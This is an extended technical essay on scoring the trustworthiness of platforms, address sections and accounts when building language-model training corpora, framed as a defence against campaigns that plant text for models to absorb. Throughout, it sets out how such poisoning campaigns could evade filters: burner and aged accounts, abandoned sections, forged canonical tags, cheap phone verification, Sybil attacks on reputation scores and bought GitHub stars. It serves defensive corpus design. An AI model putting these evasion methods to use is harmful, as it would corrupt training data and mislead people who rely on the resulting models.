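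Averaging page labels across a whole platform works badly. If the collection holds 40 phishing pages and 60 genuine ones from the same blog host, the host counts as reliable, and so do its 40 phishing pages. With the numbers reversed, the 40 genuine pages count as unreliable. The result also depends on which pages the researchers collected. Phishing researchers look for phishing pages, so their sample can make a platform look much worse than it is.

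In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) tried to predict credibility scores for domains that no human has rated. They built a graph of 45 million domains from a December 2024 crawl and used existing scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for about 11,500 of the rated domains. Always guessing the average gave a mean error of 0.167. A model that used the domains' text lowered this to 0.137, and the best model that used only links reached 0.129. Text and links both help predict credibility, but the predictions are still far from exact.

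For the text model, Kondrup and colleagues represented each domain by its three longest and three shortest documents. That may be adequate for a small news site, but GitHub.com had about 20,000 documents in the crawl, so six documents represented the work of thousands of people. A campaign could also exploit this method, because anyone who publishes one of the longest files on a platform can affect the text the model uses to predict the whole platform's score.

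### Spam on blog hosts in 2006

Search engines faced the same choice before corpus builders did. In *Spam Double-Funnel* (2007), Wang, Ma and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, studied spam pages that redirect visitors to advertising sites. They chose 1,000 search terms that spammers often targeted, such as drug names and ringtones, and collected the top 50 results for each from three search engines in September 2006. They repeated the test in October with 1,000 terms that advertisers bid on.

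| | Terms that spammers targeted | Terms that advertisers bid on |
|---|---|---|
| Unique URLs collected | 101,585 | 95,753 |
| Spam URLs found | 12,635 | 6,153 |
| Share of all spam appearances that were on blogspot.com | 22% | 29% |
| Share of blogspot.com URLs in the results that were spam | 77% | 75% |

A search engine that trusted blogspot.com as a whole would have accepted more spam from it than from any other domain. But these percentages cover only the blogspot.com pages that ranked highly for heavily spammed searches. Ordinary blogs about gardening or family life would rarely appear in those results, so the share of spam across the whole platform could have been much lower.

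The first test also allows a rough estimate of how many legitimate pages a ban would have removed. The researchers found 2,244 spam URLs on blogspot.com. If these were 77% of the platform's URLs in the results, a ban would also have removed about 670 others, though some of those may have been spam of a kind the researchers weren't looking for. For these searches, a ban does less harm than full trust unless losing a legitimate page is at least 3.3 times as bad as admitting a spam page. The same calculation for the whole platform could easily favour keeping it.

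Wang and colleagues advised search engines against simply blacklisting the 15 domains with the most spam, because none of them hosted only spam. Two of the 15 belonged to the US Agency for International Development and the Organization of American States, which weren't blog or web hosts but had redirect pages that spammers exploited. Older free hosts such as GeoCities and Tripod had less spam than some newer and smaller ones, so a platform's size was a poor guide to how much spam it held.

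Their alternative was to follow the redirects. Thousands of throwaway blogs led to far fewer domains that the spammers controlled, and a search engine could block those domains instead. A corpus builder can do something similar when planted posts promote a website, as in the Solana fraud. This doesn't work against a campaign meant to make a model absorb a claim, because those posts don't need to link to anything.

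### Google's ban on co.cc

In 2011 Google banned an entire platform, co.cc, from its search results. The Korean company that owned the domain gave away names under it, so anyone could open a site at an address such as example.co.cc. According to The Register's *Google dumps all 11+ million .co.cc sites from its results* (2011), the company claimed 11.4 million registered names and 5.7 million user accounts. Customers could also buy 15,000 names at once for $1,000, or about seven cents each.

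On June 17, Google's *Protecting users from malware hosted on bulk subdomain services* (2011) reported finding more than 50,000 malware domains under a single provider in some cases, and warned that Google's malware scanners might now flag a provider's whole domain. About two weeks later, Google removed co.cc from its search results. A Google employee, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Wipes Out Any Site On CO.CC* (2011), said the company reserved the right to act against a whole free host if "a very large fraction" of its sites were spammy or low in quality.

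The removal affected many honest sites. Virus Bulletin's *Google delists all domains from its index* (2011) reported that a quick search on Yahoo or Bing, which had not removed co.cc, still found many legitimate sites there. Commenters on Google's June post complained of losing a personal site, a new blog and a university course website. One said they couldn't afford a domain name, and another pointed out that a .com name cost only $10 a year.

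We don't know what proportion of sites on co.cc were bad, so we don't know how many honest sites Google punished. Some commenters put the proportion below 0.5%, arguing that Google had punished 11 million sites for the faults of 50,000. But Google's post didn't name the provider with 50,000 malware domains, and the figure left out sites that were merely spam.

Google also invited owners of good sites to ask for reconsideration, and advised people whose host handled abuse badly to look for a better one. Owners could act because they could see that their sites had disappeared from search. A corpus builder usually lacks this remedy. A blogger whose platform is missing from a training corpus will probably never find out, so the builder can't count on complaints to reveal a mistake.

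### What gets through under each policy

The three policies admit different amounts of planted text, depending on how the campaign uses its accounts. For a capped platform, the amount also depends on how the builder chooses which pages to keep.

| Campaign | Trusted platform | Capped, pages chosen at random | Capped, best-linked pages first | Banned platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific new account | Admitted | Reduced in proportion | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
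| Many burner accounts | Admitted | Reduced in proportion | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
| A few aged accounts | Admitted | Reduced in proportion | Admitted if the accounts attract links | Excluded |
| Comments on other people's pages | Admitted | Reduced in proportion, on average | Largely admitted on popular pages | Excluded here, but possible on other sites |

If the builder scores the platform as a whole, a new account with 250 posts gets the same score as the platform's most respected author. A campaign then has no reason to buy aged accounts or spread its posts across burner accounts, except to avoid the platform's own moderators.

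A cap reduces planted and honest text by the same proportion when the builder picks pages at random. In the earlier example of a platform with 9,800 honest documents and 200 planted ones, a cap of 1,000 keeps about 980 honest documents and 20 planted ones, discarding 90% of the honest text. To get 200 planted documents through, the campaign would have to publish 2,450. That would also reduce the honest documents in the sample to 800, because both kinds count toward the cap.

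A single automated account can easily publish 2,450 documents. Using burners would take 2,450 accounts, one for each document, and doing this by hand at Secondary Infektion's pace would take more than a year of full-time work. Five aged accounts would need to post 490 documents each, which moderators might notice. The cap does limit the damage, to at most 1,000 documents per campaign from this platform in the corpus.

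Choosing the best-linked pages first would exclude most new accounts, including most honest beginners. It would also favour campaigns that comment on popular pages, because a page selected for the links to its article enters the corpus with its comments.

A ban stops all four kinds of campaign on the platform, but it also removes every honest document there. It doesn't stop comments on a newspaper's website or copies of the same text on another blog host. A builder who banned ten of the platforms that Secondary Infektion typically used would have removed only about 80 items, or 3% of the operation's known output.

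## Dividing a platform by address

A builder who doesn't want to trust or ban a whole platform can divide it using the rest of the address. Every crawled page comes with its full address, so this requires neither usernames nor the platform's cooperation. How well it works depends on what the platform's engineers put in the address.

### What the addresses identify

In this table, words in capitals stand for the parts that vary.

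| Type of page | Address pattern | What the varying part identifies | Author, community or neither | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit thread | `www.reddit.com/r/NAME/comments/…` | A subreddit | Community | Everyone who posted or commented |
| Reddit profile post | `www.reddit.com/user/NAME/comments/…` | An account | Author of the post | The commenters |
| Reddit short link | `redd.it/ID` | A thread number | Neither | Community and authors, unless the crawler follows the redirect |
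| Medium article | `medium.com/@NAME/…` or `NAME.medium.com/…` | An account | Author | Readers who responded |
| Article in a Medium publication | `medium.com/NAME/…` | A publication that may have many writers | Community | The writer of each article |
| GitHub repository | `github.com/OWNER/REPO/…` | An account or organisation, and one of its projects | Owner, who may not be the author | Other contributors and the origin of copied files |
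| GitHub raw file | `raw.githubusercontent.com/OWNER/REPO/…` | An account or organisation, and one of its projects | Owner, who may not be the author | Contributors, and the connection to github.com |
| GitHub Pages site | `OWNER.github.io/…` | An account or organisation | Owner, who may not be the author | Other contributors |
| Substack post | `NAME.substack.com/p/…` | A publication | Often one author | Guest writers and commenters |
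| Blogger or WordPress.com post | `NAME.blogspot.com/…` or `NAME.wordpress.com/…` | A blog | Often one author | Co-authors, commenters and the owner's other blogs |

A builder has to write a separate rule for each platform, because the same part of an address can mean different things on different platforms. A subdomain of Substack usually belongs to one writer, but a subdomain of Fandom, a host for fan encyclopedias, belongs to a whole community of editors. In December 2025, Common Crawl captured 1.4 million Fandom pages on 8,944 hosts. Some subdomains don't belong to any writer. Netify, a vendor of network-monitoring software, lists codingbeauty.medium.com alongside cdn-images-1.medium.com, which serves images.

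If a Reddit thread in r/homebakers has one post and 200 comments, a section score gives all 201 texts the same value, whether they came from an experienced baker or a burner account advertising flour. An account that comments in 30 subreddits also gets 30 different scores, none based on its own record.

### Using the private suffix division

The private division of the Public Suffix List can do some of this splitting automatically, but not every platform in the table has an entry. Debian's August 2025 copy of the list, *public_suffix_list*, includes blogspot.com, github.io and githubusercontent.com. It has no entry under the name of Medium or of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, though WordPress.com could be listed under another name. A search-marketing blog post, *how chatgpt uses the public suffix list*, is weak evidence, but it reports that Substack isn't on the list either.

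The list also changes often. Cygwin's *Updated*, a software announcement from January 2026, mentions a new section for the website builder Wix, and Debian's package tracker later showed a version dated November 14, 2026. A builder should search the current file for each platform's domain, which takes a few minutes. If a platform with author subdomains is missing, the builder can add its domain to a local copy.

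Even a listed domain may not split usefully. Software that uses the private division treats raw.githubusercontent.com as one site because githubusercontent.com has an entry. But that host serves files from every public repository on GitHub, and the owner's name is in the path, which the list doesn't cover.

The newest version of the list isn't always the best one for an old crawl. The maintainers removed Blogspot's country domains, according to a note on an update to *publicsuffix*, the Go programming language's copy of the list. Blogger used to show blogs at addresses such as annabakes.blogspot.co.uk, and older crawls contain many of these addresses. A newer version of the list merges those blogs into blogspot.co.uk, because it has an entry for co.uk but not for blogspot.co.uk, whereas an older version separates them. The simplest solution is to use a version from about the same date as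 the crawl, or to add the old entries back.

The builder's software may also include an old version. Go's previous copy dated from August 2023 and its replacement from March 2025.

### One author at several addresses

Medium and Substack let writers use their own domains. A newsletter could start at annabakes.substack.com and later move to annabakes.com. A builder who scores by address would then treat the newsletter as two sources, each with only part of the writer's record. Substack also shows posts under open.substack.com/pub/annabakes, and a Medium writer can have articles under a path, a subdomain and the custom domains of several publications.

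Moving to a new domain leaves an author's record at the old address, which hurts an honest writer with a good record and helps a campaign with a bad one. The move also hides the platform, so a rule for Substack has no effect on annabakes.com. If the builder ranks domains by their links, annabakes.com may have no links at first, while a new blog on blogspot.com gets the platform's rank. A campaign would then do better to stay on the platform, and an honest writer who pays for a domain may lose standing.

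A builder can reconnect some of these addresses. Platforms often redirect a blog's old address to its new one, and the crawler may have recorded the redirect. Medium articles usually keep the same identifier at the end of their address when they move. Many pages have a canonical tag, a line of markup that gives the page's preferred address, but whoever controls the page can put any address in it. A campaign could publish planted text on its own site and add a canonical tag pointing to a respected newspaper, so the builder should accept the tag only if the page it points to contains the same text.

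Copies are harder to handle because the original author often doesn't control them. On GitHub, anyone can fork a public repository, which copies all its files under a new owner's name. Other websites copy forum threads and articles for advertising revenue. The private division can add to the problem because it includes translate.goog, where Google's translation service gives each translated site its own host name. Software that uses the division would treat a translated copy as a new source, so a blocklist entry for the original wouldn't cover it.

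When several addresses hold the same text, the builder has to choose which score to use:

- If the builder takes the highest score, a campaign can improve a planted article's standing by pasting it into a well-rated section that accepts anything.
- If the builder takes the lowest, a campaign can bury an honest article by copying it to a spam blog.
- If the builder uses the address that the crawler found first, neither trick works reliably, but the crawler sometimes finds a copy before the original.

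When a document appears at several addresses, a reasonable compromise is to give it the highest score among those where someone other than the poster decides what to publish. If there are none, the builder can use the score of the address found first. The builder has to choose the score before deduplication discards the other addresses.

### How corpora have selected sections

Corpus builders have mostly used addresses to find text on a subject or to exclude adult content, and much less to judge trust.

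*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes selecting web pages first by site and then by path. The model's builders started with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and trained a small classifier to find similar pages in Common Crawl. To train it on more varied examples, they grouped all of Common Crawl by domain and calculated what share of each domain's pages the classifier had collected. They considered a domain mathematical if the share was over 10%, as it was for mathoverflow.net, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.

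Next, within those domains, they marked by hand the addresses that held mathematics, such as mathoverflow.net/questions. The classifier had missed some pages at those addresses, so they added these pages to its training examples and repeated the process.

At this step, a page's address counted for more than how the classifier rated its text. That makes sense on MathOverflow, where users vote down and close poor questions. But if a builder marked a section that nobody moderates, a campaign's pages could end up in the training examples and affect what the classifier accepts in the next round.

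The 10% test can also miss good sections of large platforms. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a report on a later mathematics corpus, reports that mathematical content makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl. In the December 2025 crawl, the classifier would have to collect more than 1.9 million pages from blogspot.com before anyone looked for mathematics there. A blog with 500 pages on number theory would easily pass if it were tested as a separate host. *DeepSeekMath* defines a domain as pages with the same "base URL", which could mean a host or a registered domain. A builder who borrows the method should run the test on each host, and on each subreddit or path where a platform is divided that way.

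*OpenWebMath* (2023) relied more on inspection. It reviewed by hand the domains with the most documents and the most text, blacklisted poor ones, and removed types of page such as user profiles and search results. The finished corpus drew on 131,206 domains, but the top 100 held 46% of the characters, so someone could check the sources of almost half the text by looking at 100 sites. This kind of check would probably miss a small campaign, whose pages would be on one of the other domains or deep inside a large one.

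Later corpora have inherited these choices. *Nemotron-CC-Math* took page addresses from OpenWebMath, MegaMath and two other collections, then retrieved about 230 million pages from 98 Common Crawl snapshots. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) included parts of both Nemotron-CC-Math and MegaMath. An address selected in 2023 can therefore bring text into a 2026 corpus without anyone reconsidering its source.

Reusing addresses saves a lot of work, but a section may have lost its moderators since someone chose it. When the collections of addresses are public, a campaign can also search them for pages it could still change, such as a wiki page anyone can edit or a page on an expired domain. It couldn't alter the snapshots used for *Nemotron-CC-Math*, which end in 2024, but it could affect a successor dataset that retrieves the same addresses from newer crawls.

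Subreddit lists can also be used to exclude text. For Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) excluded all text from more than 26,000 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that contained adult material. They made the list by merging several existing records of banned subreddits and adding any subreddit where more than 10% of posts had an adult-content label.

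A Reddit ban is some evidence that a community is untrustworthy, because Reddit bans communities for spam and manipulation as well as for abuse. But a list of banned subreddits only includes those that someone has already caught, and their members can start again under a new name. The list also depends on Reddit's standards, so it would omit the data-poisoning group that Reddit tolerates as satire. A builder could add the group by hand and lose almost no honest text, although its members' posts in other subreddits would remain.

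### Google's site reputation abuse policy

Google has faced a similar problem with websites that let third parties benefit from their reputation. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, gives the example of a reputable medical website that hosts a third party's page about online casinos. The casino page ranks well in search because of the medical site's reputation.

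Google announced a policy against this practice in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May, using human reviewers. In November, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) changed the policy so that a site could no longer excuse such pages by showing that its own staff had supervised them or that it partly owned the business behind them.

According to the same post, reviewers enforcing the policy can penalise only the offending part of a site. The post also describes separate Google systems that identify sections independent of the main site or "starkly different" from it, and rank them as if they were standalone sites. Google doesn't consider this a demotion, since the section only loses the benefit of its host's reputation.

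A corpus builder could use both separation and penalties. Suppose a medical site has a trust score of 0.9 and the builder gives unknown sites 0.5. Separating the site's casino section would lower that section's score from 0.9 to 0.5, while a penalty might lower it to 0.1. The builder needs evidence that the section is bad to justify a penalty, but only evidence that it differs from the rest of the site to separate it. A builder who already sorts documents by topic can measure that difference. Topic sorting would distinguish casino pages from the rest of a medical site, but not a covert advertisement for peptides from the other posts in r/biohackers.

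The approach fits newspapers and universities better than platforms. Google describes site reputation abuse as exploiting a reputation that a site earned mainly from its own content, and Reddit and Medium publish little of their own. Google counts users' posts as third-party content, but hosting them isn't a violation in itself. A platform has no main site to compare a section with, so the builder needs to score each section separately from the start.

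Publishers objected strongly to the penalties. They complained that the policy systematically disadvantaged them in search results and reduced their advertising income, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU investigates Google over potential Digital Markets Act breach* describes the concern that Google was penalising legitimate commercial partnerships that help pay for journalism.

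On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened proceedings to determine whether Google was giving publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires (EUbusiness, *Brussels opens probe into Google ‘demoting’ some publishers in search results*, 2025). Google's chief search scientist, Pandu Nayak, called the investigation misguided. Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, argued that the Commission was defending large publishers' income from spam while ignoring thousands of independent sites that had lost their search traffic.

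Google offered concessions in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). On August 28, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 its penalties would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). In those countries, Google may still separate a section so that it ranks independently over time. The penalties continue elsewhere, and some sites can now take disputes to mediation after asking for reconsideration.

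According to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, a Commission spokesman welcomed the change, said the policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", and said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new rules. As PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) points out, Google didn't say in its announcement that the proceedings have ended.

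PPC Land also notes that separation and penalties may have much the same effect on a page that ranked well only because of its host. The difference matters more for a good section, which can earn its own reputation after separation but is held down by a penalty. A corpus builder who is unsure about a section should therefore separate it before considering a penalty.

### How a campaign would respond

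Section scores can make a campaign harder to run when it needs to post in a moderated community. Suppose the campaign wants 250 documents in the corpus, and a subreddit's moderators delete 80% of its posts before the crawler arrives. It would have to publish 1,250 posts, and would probably lose many accounts. A ban on a whole subject, like the one in r/biohackers, makes the campaign harder still.

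A campaign aimed only at training data doesn't need readers, so it can avoid this difficulty by posting elsewhere. If the builder gives an unmoderated subreddit the same score as a well-run one, the campaign needs only 250 posts there. The protection is therefore limited by the most weakly moderated section that the builder trusts.

The builder could try to measure moderation by looking for the "removed" markers that Reddit often leaves where moderators have deleted something. A subreddit with many posts and no such markers may be unmoderated. This is only a rough guide, because some small communities rarely need to delete anything, and a campaign that runs its own subreddit could post rubbish there and remove it to look diligent.

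Creating a section is usually free. Anyone with an account can open many GitHub repositories, Substack publications, or blogs on Blogger or WordPress.com. Reddit restricts who can create a subreddit, but an older account would normally qualify. If new sections inherit the platform's score, a campaign can replace each section the builder blocks with a new one in good standing.

Distrusting new sections would stop this, but the builder would lose a lot of text from honest writers. Suppose the builder requires at least 20 crawled pages before trusting a Substack publication. Substack's hosts averaged about 6.45 pages each in the December 2025 crawl. Since every host had at least one page, at most (6.45 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 29%, could have had 20 or more. At least 71% of the hosts would fail, and most of them probably belong to ordinary writers. Combining several crawls would help established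 publications, but not new ones.

An abandoned section can be more useful to a campaign than a new one because it already has a good record. Reddit lets people apply to take over subreddits whose moderators have become inactive. On GitHub, someone can often claim a username after its previous owner gives it up, and would then inherit any score attached to that address. Scoring a section separately for each year would limit the damage. Posts from the years when it was well run would keep their good score, but that score would not carry over to recent posts.

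Consider again the platform with 10,000 documents, 200 of them planted by a campaign's 20 accounts. If all 20 accounts post in a subreddit that the campaign created, the builder can block that subreddit and remove all 200 planted documents without losing any honest ones. Section scores do very little against a campaign that spreads its posts across many subreddits.

Now suppose the platform has 20 subreddits with 500 documents each, and one planted account posts ten of the documents in each subreddit. The planted share is then 2% in every subreddit and 2% across the platform, so dividing the platform by address gives the builder no advantage.

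Where the address includes an owner, the builder can at least stop a campaign from escaping a bad score by opening another section. Google warns site owners that moving penalised content to another subdirectory or subdomain doesn't solve the problem and may lead to broader action against the site. The builder can apply the same principle on GitHub by scoring `github.com/OWNER` instead of each repository. Reddit thread addresses don't include an owner, so the builder needs usernames to connect one account's posts across subreddits.

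## Scoring accounts

An account score covers everything posted under one username across a platform. It could expose a campaign that evades section scores by spreading its posts across many subreddits. But platforms keep the best evidence about fake accounts private, and campaigns can buy or manufacture much of the remaining evidence.

### What an account score could use

| Signal | In a crawled page | In an archive or licensed feed | How a campaign can get it |
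|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Usually missing, except on profile pages | The creation date, or the date of the first archived post | Wait, or buy an old account |
| Posting history | Only the posts the crawler happened to collect | Most public posts | Publish ordinary posts first |
| Votes, stars and followers | Sometimes a total | Usually a total; on GitHub, also the accounts that gave the stars | Buy them |
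| Moderation record | Some markers where moderators removed a post | More removals, but rarely the reasons | Obey the rules until it is time to plant text |
| Verified identity | Sometimes a badge | Depends on the licence | Pay someone to verify, or steal a verified account |
| Links to other accounts | Replies, and some lists of followers | A fuller record of replies | Keep the accounts from interacting |

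Software should measure an account's age on the day of each post. If it measures age as of today, a burner account that posted once in 2021 will look well established in 2026. It also matters whether the account kept posting afterwards, which a builder can check because corpora always contain old text.

A moderation record is more useful as evidence against an account than in its favour. If moderators in several subreddits have removed an account's posts, the account probably deserves a low score, but a clean record may only mean that the account posts where nobody moderates.

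Deleted accounts need separate treatment. When someone deletes a Reddit account, the posts stay up but "[deleted]" replaces the username. A campaign could delete its accounts after posting to hide the connection between them. Many honest people also delete their accounts, often for privacy. Software that treats "[deleted]" as one author would give all these unrelated people the same score.

### Where a builder can get the data

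A crawled Reddit thread contains usernames, so a builder who keeps them during text extraction can group the posts by account. But each group will be incomplete. Common Crawl captures only a small fraction of GitHub, for example, so someone who had contributed there for ten years might appear in a crawl once or not at all. An account that looks new may just be one whose pages the crawler rarely visited.

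Platform archives are better sources of account data. GH Archive has recorded public activity on GitHub since 2011, including which accounts starred which projects. For Reddit, researchers long relied on Pushshift, an independent archive of posts and comments with usernames, dates and vote totals. Dolma's Reddit text comes from Pushshift. Reddit cut off Pushshift's open access in 2023, so this data is getting old.

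Reddit has restricted crawling too. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may collect, to exclude crawlers that have no agreement with the company. In 2025 it sued Anthropic and Perplexity over alleged scraping. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but Common Crawl obeys it, so datasets built from Common Crawl probably contain little recent Reddit text.

Large companies can pay for access instead. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have content deals with Reddit, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives the reported price of Google's licence as $60 million a year. Reddit's data interface supplies usernames, posting times and vote totals, but the full terms of these deals aren't public. A builder negotiating a licence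 should ask for account creation dates and for updates when Reddit suspends an account for manipulation. Reddit may suspend an account a year after the planted post, when the builder already has the text but can still remove it from the next corpus.

Reddit collects much more data about accounts than it publishes. In 2021 it accidentally showed some volunteer moderators notices from its internal anti-spam system. One notice, published in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), concerned an account about an hour and a half old, with four reports against it and a karma of −1 (karma is Reddit's running total of votes on someone's posts). The notice also listed the user's internet provider, email domain, browser and language settings, and what looks like a fingerprint of the encrypted connection. Corpus builders don't have these details, which can reveal that one person is running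 50 accounts.

### Many accounts, one owner

A builder who trusts an account because many other accounts recommend it is assuming that those accounts belong to different people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is to establish in peer-to-peer networks, where computers work together without a central operator. The same reasoning applies wherever strangers can register names.

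Suppose a system tests each new identity by making it use a resource such as computing power. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ different people, rounded down. Making the test harder doesn't help, because it would exclude the weakest honest participants first.

Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass it repeatedly, using the same resources under a new name each time. Platforms register people one at a time, so they have this weakness. If signing up takes five minutes of puzzles and email checks, one person can open 250 accounts in about 21 hours.

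Account age is in one respect an even weaker test, since 250 accounts can all age a year at the same time without any work. A requirement to post regularly takes more work to meet because each account needs its own posts, but a language model can write them.

Letting established accounts vouch for new ones creates a different problem. If the system accepts any newcomer that q accepted accounts vouch for, an attacker who controls q accepted accounts can get an unlimited number of fakes accepted. If q is five, the attacker only needs to buy five aged accounts.

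An attacker with the resources for only one identity can also exploit vouching if honest participants check newcomers at different times. The attacker presents one name to the first q participants, another name to the next q, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and q set at five, the attacker can get 200 names accepted.

Douceur concluded that a large system without a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, the system would have to check every identity at the same time, and each identity would need more vouchers than there are bad participants. No large social platform meets these conditions.

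A platform could act as the central authority by verifying identities. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice this requires manual or in-person checks, which may be expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Many platforms ask for a phone number instead, but this check depends on how easily people can get extra numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, from researchers at the University of Cambridge, tracks what sellers charge for the text-message verification that a fake account needs. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. By platform, it was about $0.10 for X and Instagram and about $1 for WhatsApp. At the average British price,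 a campaign could verify 250 fake accounts for $25.

### The cost of distrusting newcomers

When names are this easy to create, a builder has good reason to distrust new accounts. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out why this distrust arises and how much harm it does.

In their model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each round, and each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the past behaviour of each name. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

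If players can't change their names, full cooperation is stable, because anyone who cheats is punished in the next round and gains nothing overall. But if they can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer whom everybody treats well.

One way to prevent this is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established players cheat them just often enough that starting again under a new name isn't worthwhile. If α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their encounters, according to the paper's formula.

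Each time this happens, the newcomer loses 2 points compared with cooperation and the established player gains only 1. The average player's score falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1 and about 11% when α is 0.2. The loss is greater when more of the players are new, as on a fast-growing platform.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better when the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is for everyone to trust newcomers until somebody cheats, then stop cooperating altogether. This prevents cheating in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player ends all cooperation.

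The model doesn't fit a training corpus exactly. In the model, newcomers put up with bad treatment because they expect to benefit later, but few people who post on Reddit know or care how a corpus builder scores them. Distrusting their accounts removes their text without making them more honest. People running a seeding campaign also differ from the model's cheats, because they may need each account only once and not care what happens to it afterwards.

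The model also gives every player the same chance of leaving after each round, but many real users leave almost immediately. *Newcomers and Hazing* reports that 68% of newcomers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, were never seen again, and that 60% of registered Wikipedia editors made no edits after their first 24 hours. A rule that trusts only accounts with a long record would exclude all these people. It would exclude a much smaller share of the text than of the accounts, because people who leave early write little.

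Entry fees could replace dues. If a new name costs enough, nobody gains by cheating and buying another one. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps out poor ones. The same would happen if a builder trusted only accounts with a paid badge, because a company selling peptides could buy hundreds of badges and a student with something useful to write might not buy any.

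They preferred a system that gives each person one pseudonym per community, which the person can't replace. An intermediary checks the person's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a form of encryption they compare to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other people know that each person has only one pseudonym there, but nobody can connect it to a real name. Ford and Strauss proposed issuing similar pseudonyms at in-person gatherings. The large platforms don't offer anything like this, so a corpus builder can't rely on it today.

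### Trust that starts from chosen accounts

A builder could also score accounts by their connections, such as replies, follows and stars on each other's projects, much as search engines use links to rank web pages. However, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of such scores can't resist Sybil attacks.

Their result covers symmetric scores. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabeling the accounts doesn't change it. Such a score depends only on the pattern of links and gives no account special status. Follower counts are symmetric, and so are PageRank (Google's original method of ranking pages) and the harmonic centrality that Common Crawl uses for domains.

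*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a network has four accounts, and an attacker who owns account 1 wants a better score. The attacker creates fake copies of accounts 2, 3 and 4 and links them to each other and to account 1 in the same pattern as the originals. The network now has two identical halves that meet at account 1. If account 4 has the highest score, its copy must have the same score, because a symmetric method gives equal scores to accounts with matching links. The attacker controls that copy and so has gained a better position.

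Attackers don't always need to copy a whole platform, which would take a great deal of work. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, lists a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one extra account. The theorem applies to every symmetric method except one that gives all accounts the same score. It guarantees only that, for each of these methods, there is some network on which an attack would succeed.

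The way around it is to choose a set of trusted accounts, called seeds, and let trust flow outward from them along links. A copied network then gains no trust by itself because it contains no seeds.

One such method, max-flow, treats each endorsement as a pipe with a fixed capacity. An account's score is the greatest amount of trust that can flow to it from the seeds. If honest accounts have given an attacker's account endorsements worth three units, no fake account reached only through it can score above three, however many links the fakes add among themselves. Another method, PathRank, scores an account by its shortest path from a seed, and fakes that honest users never endorse are always further away than the attacker's original account.

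Loiseau notes that neither max-flow nor PathRank lets attackers raise their own score by creating fake accounts. Under max-flow, an attacker may still overtake someone else in the ranking, but PathRank prevents this.

These guarantees apply to one account at a time, but someone running a seeding campaign cares about the total across accounts. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that under max-flow every fake account can have a reasonable score while the sum grows without limit. In the example above, 250 fakes could each score three, and a builder who accepts documents from any account scoring at least two would accept documents from all of them. To prevent this, the builder could make all the accounts behind an endorsement share its three units, so that 250 fakes would get an average of 0.012 each.

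*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is also designed to limit what an attacker gains from fake accounts rather than prevent Sybil attacks altogether. This suits a corpus builder, who can tolerate a few planted documents but not hundreds.

Seed-based methods have two other weaknesses:

- They work only if fake accounts receive few links from honest ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of SybilGuard and SybilRank, two well-known defences, and cites research showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat methods of this kind.
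- They favour accounts near the seeds. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) finds this bias in a seed-based version of PageRank and warns that a general ranking of the web may need a large set of trusted pages. If a builder chose mostly English-speaking programmers as seeds, a good writer in a Swahili cooking forum might have no connection to any of them.

The builder also needs links that indicate trust. A reply on Reddit often expresses disagreement, and a campaign can get hundreds of replies by posting something annoying. Upvotes are closer to endorsements, but Reddit publishes only the totals, not who voted. GitHub shows who starred a project, which makes it the easiest of the five platforms for this method.

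### Buying a good record

GitHub stars are visible and easy to buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a search for accounts that gave stars in suspicious patterns. The researchers identified 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. The activity grew rapidly in 2024, and most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. The stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

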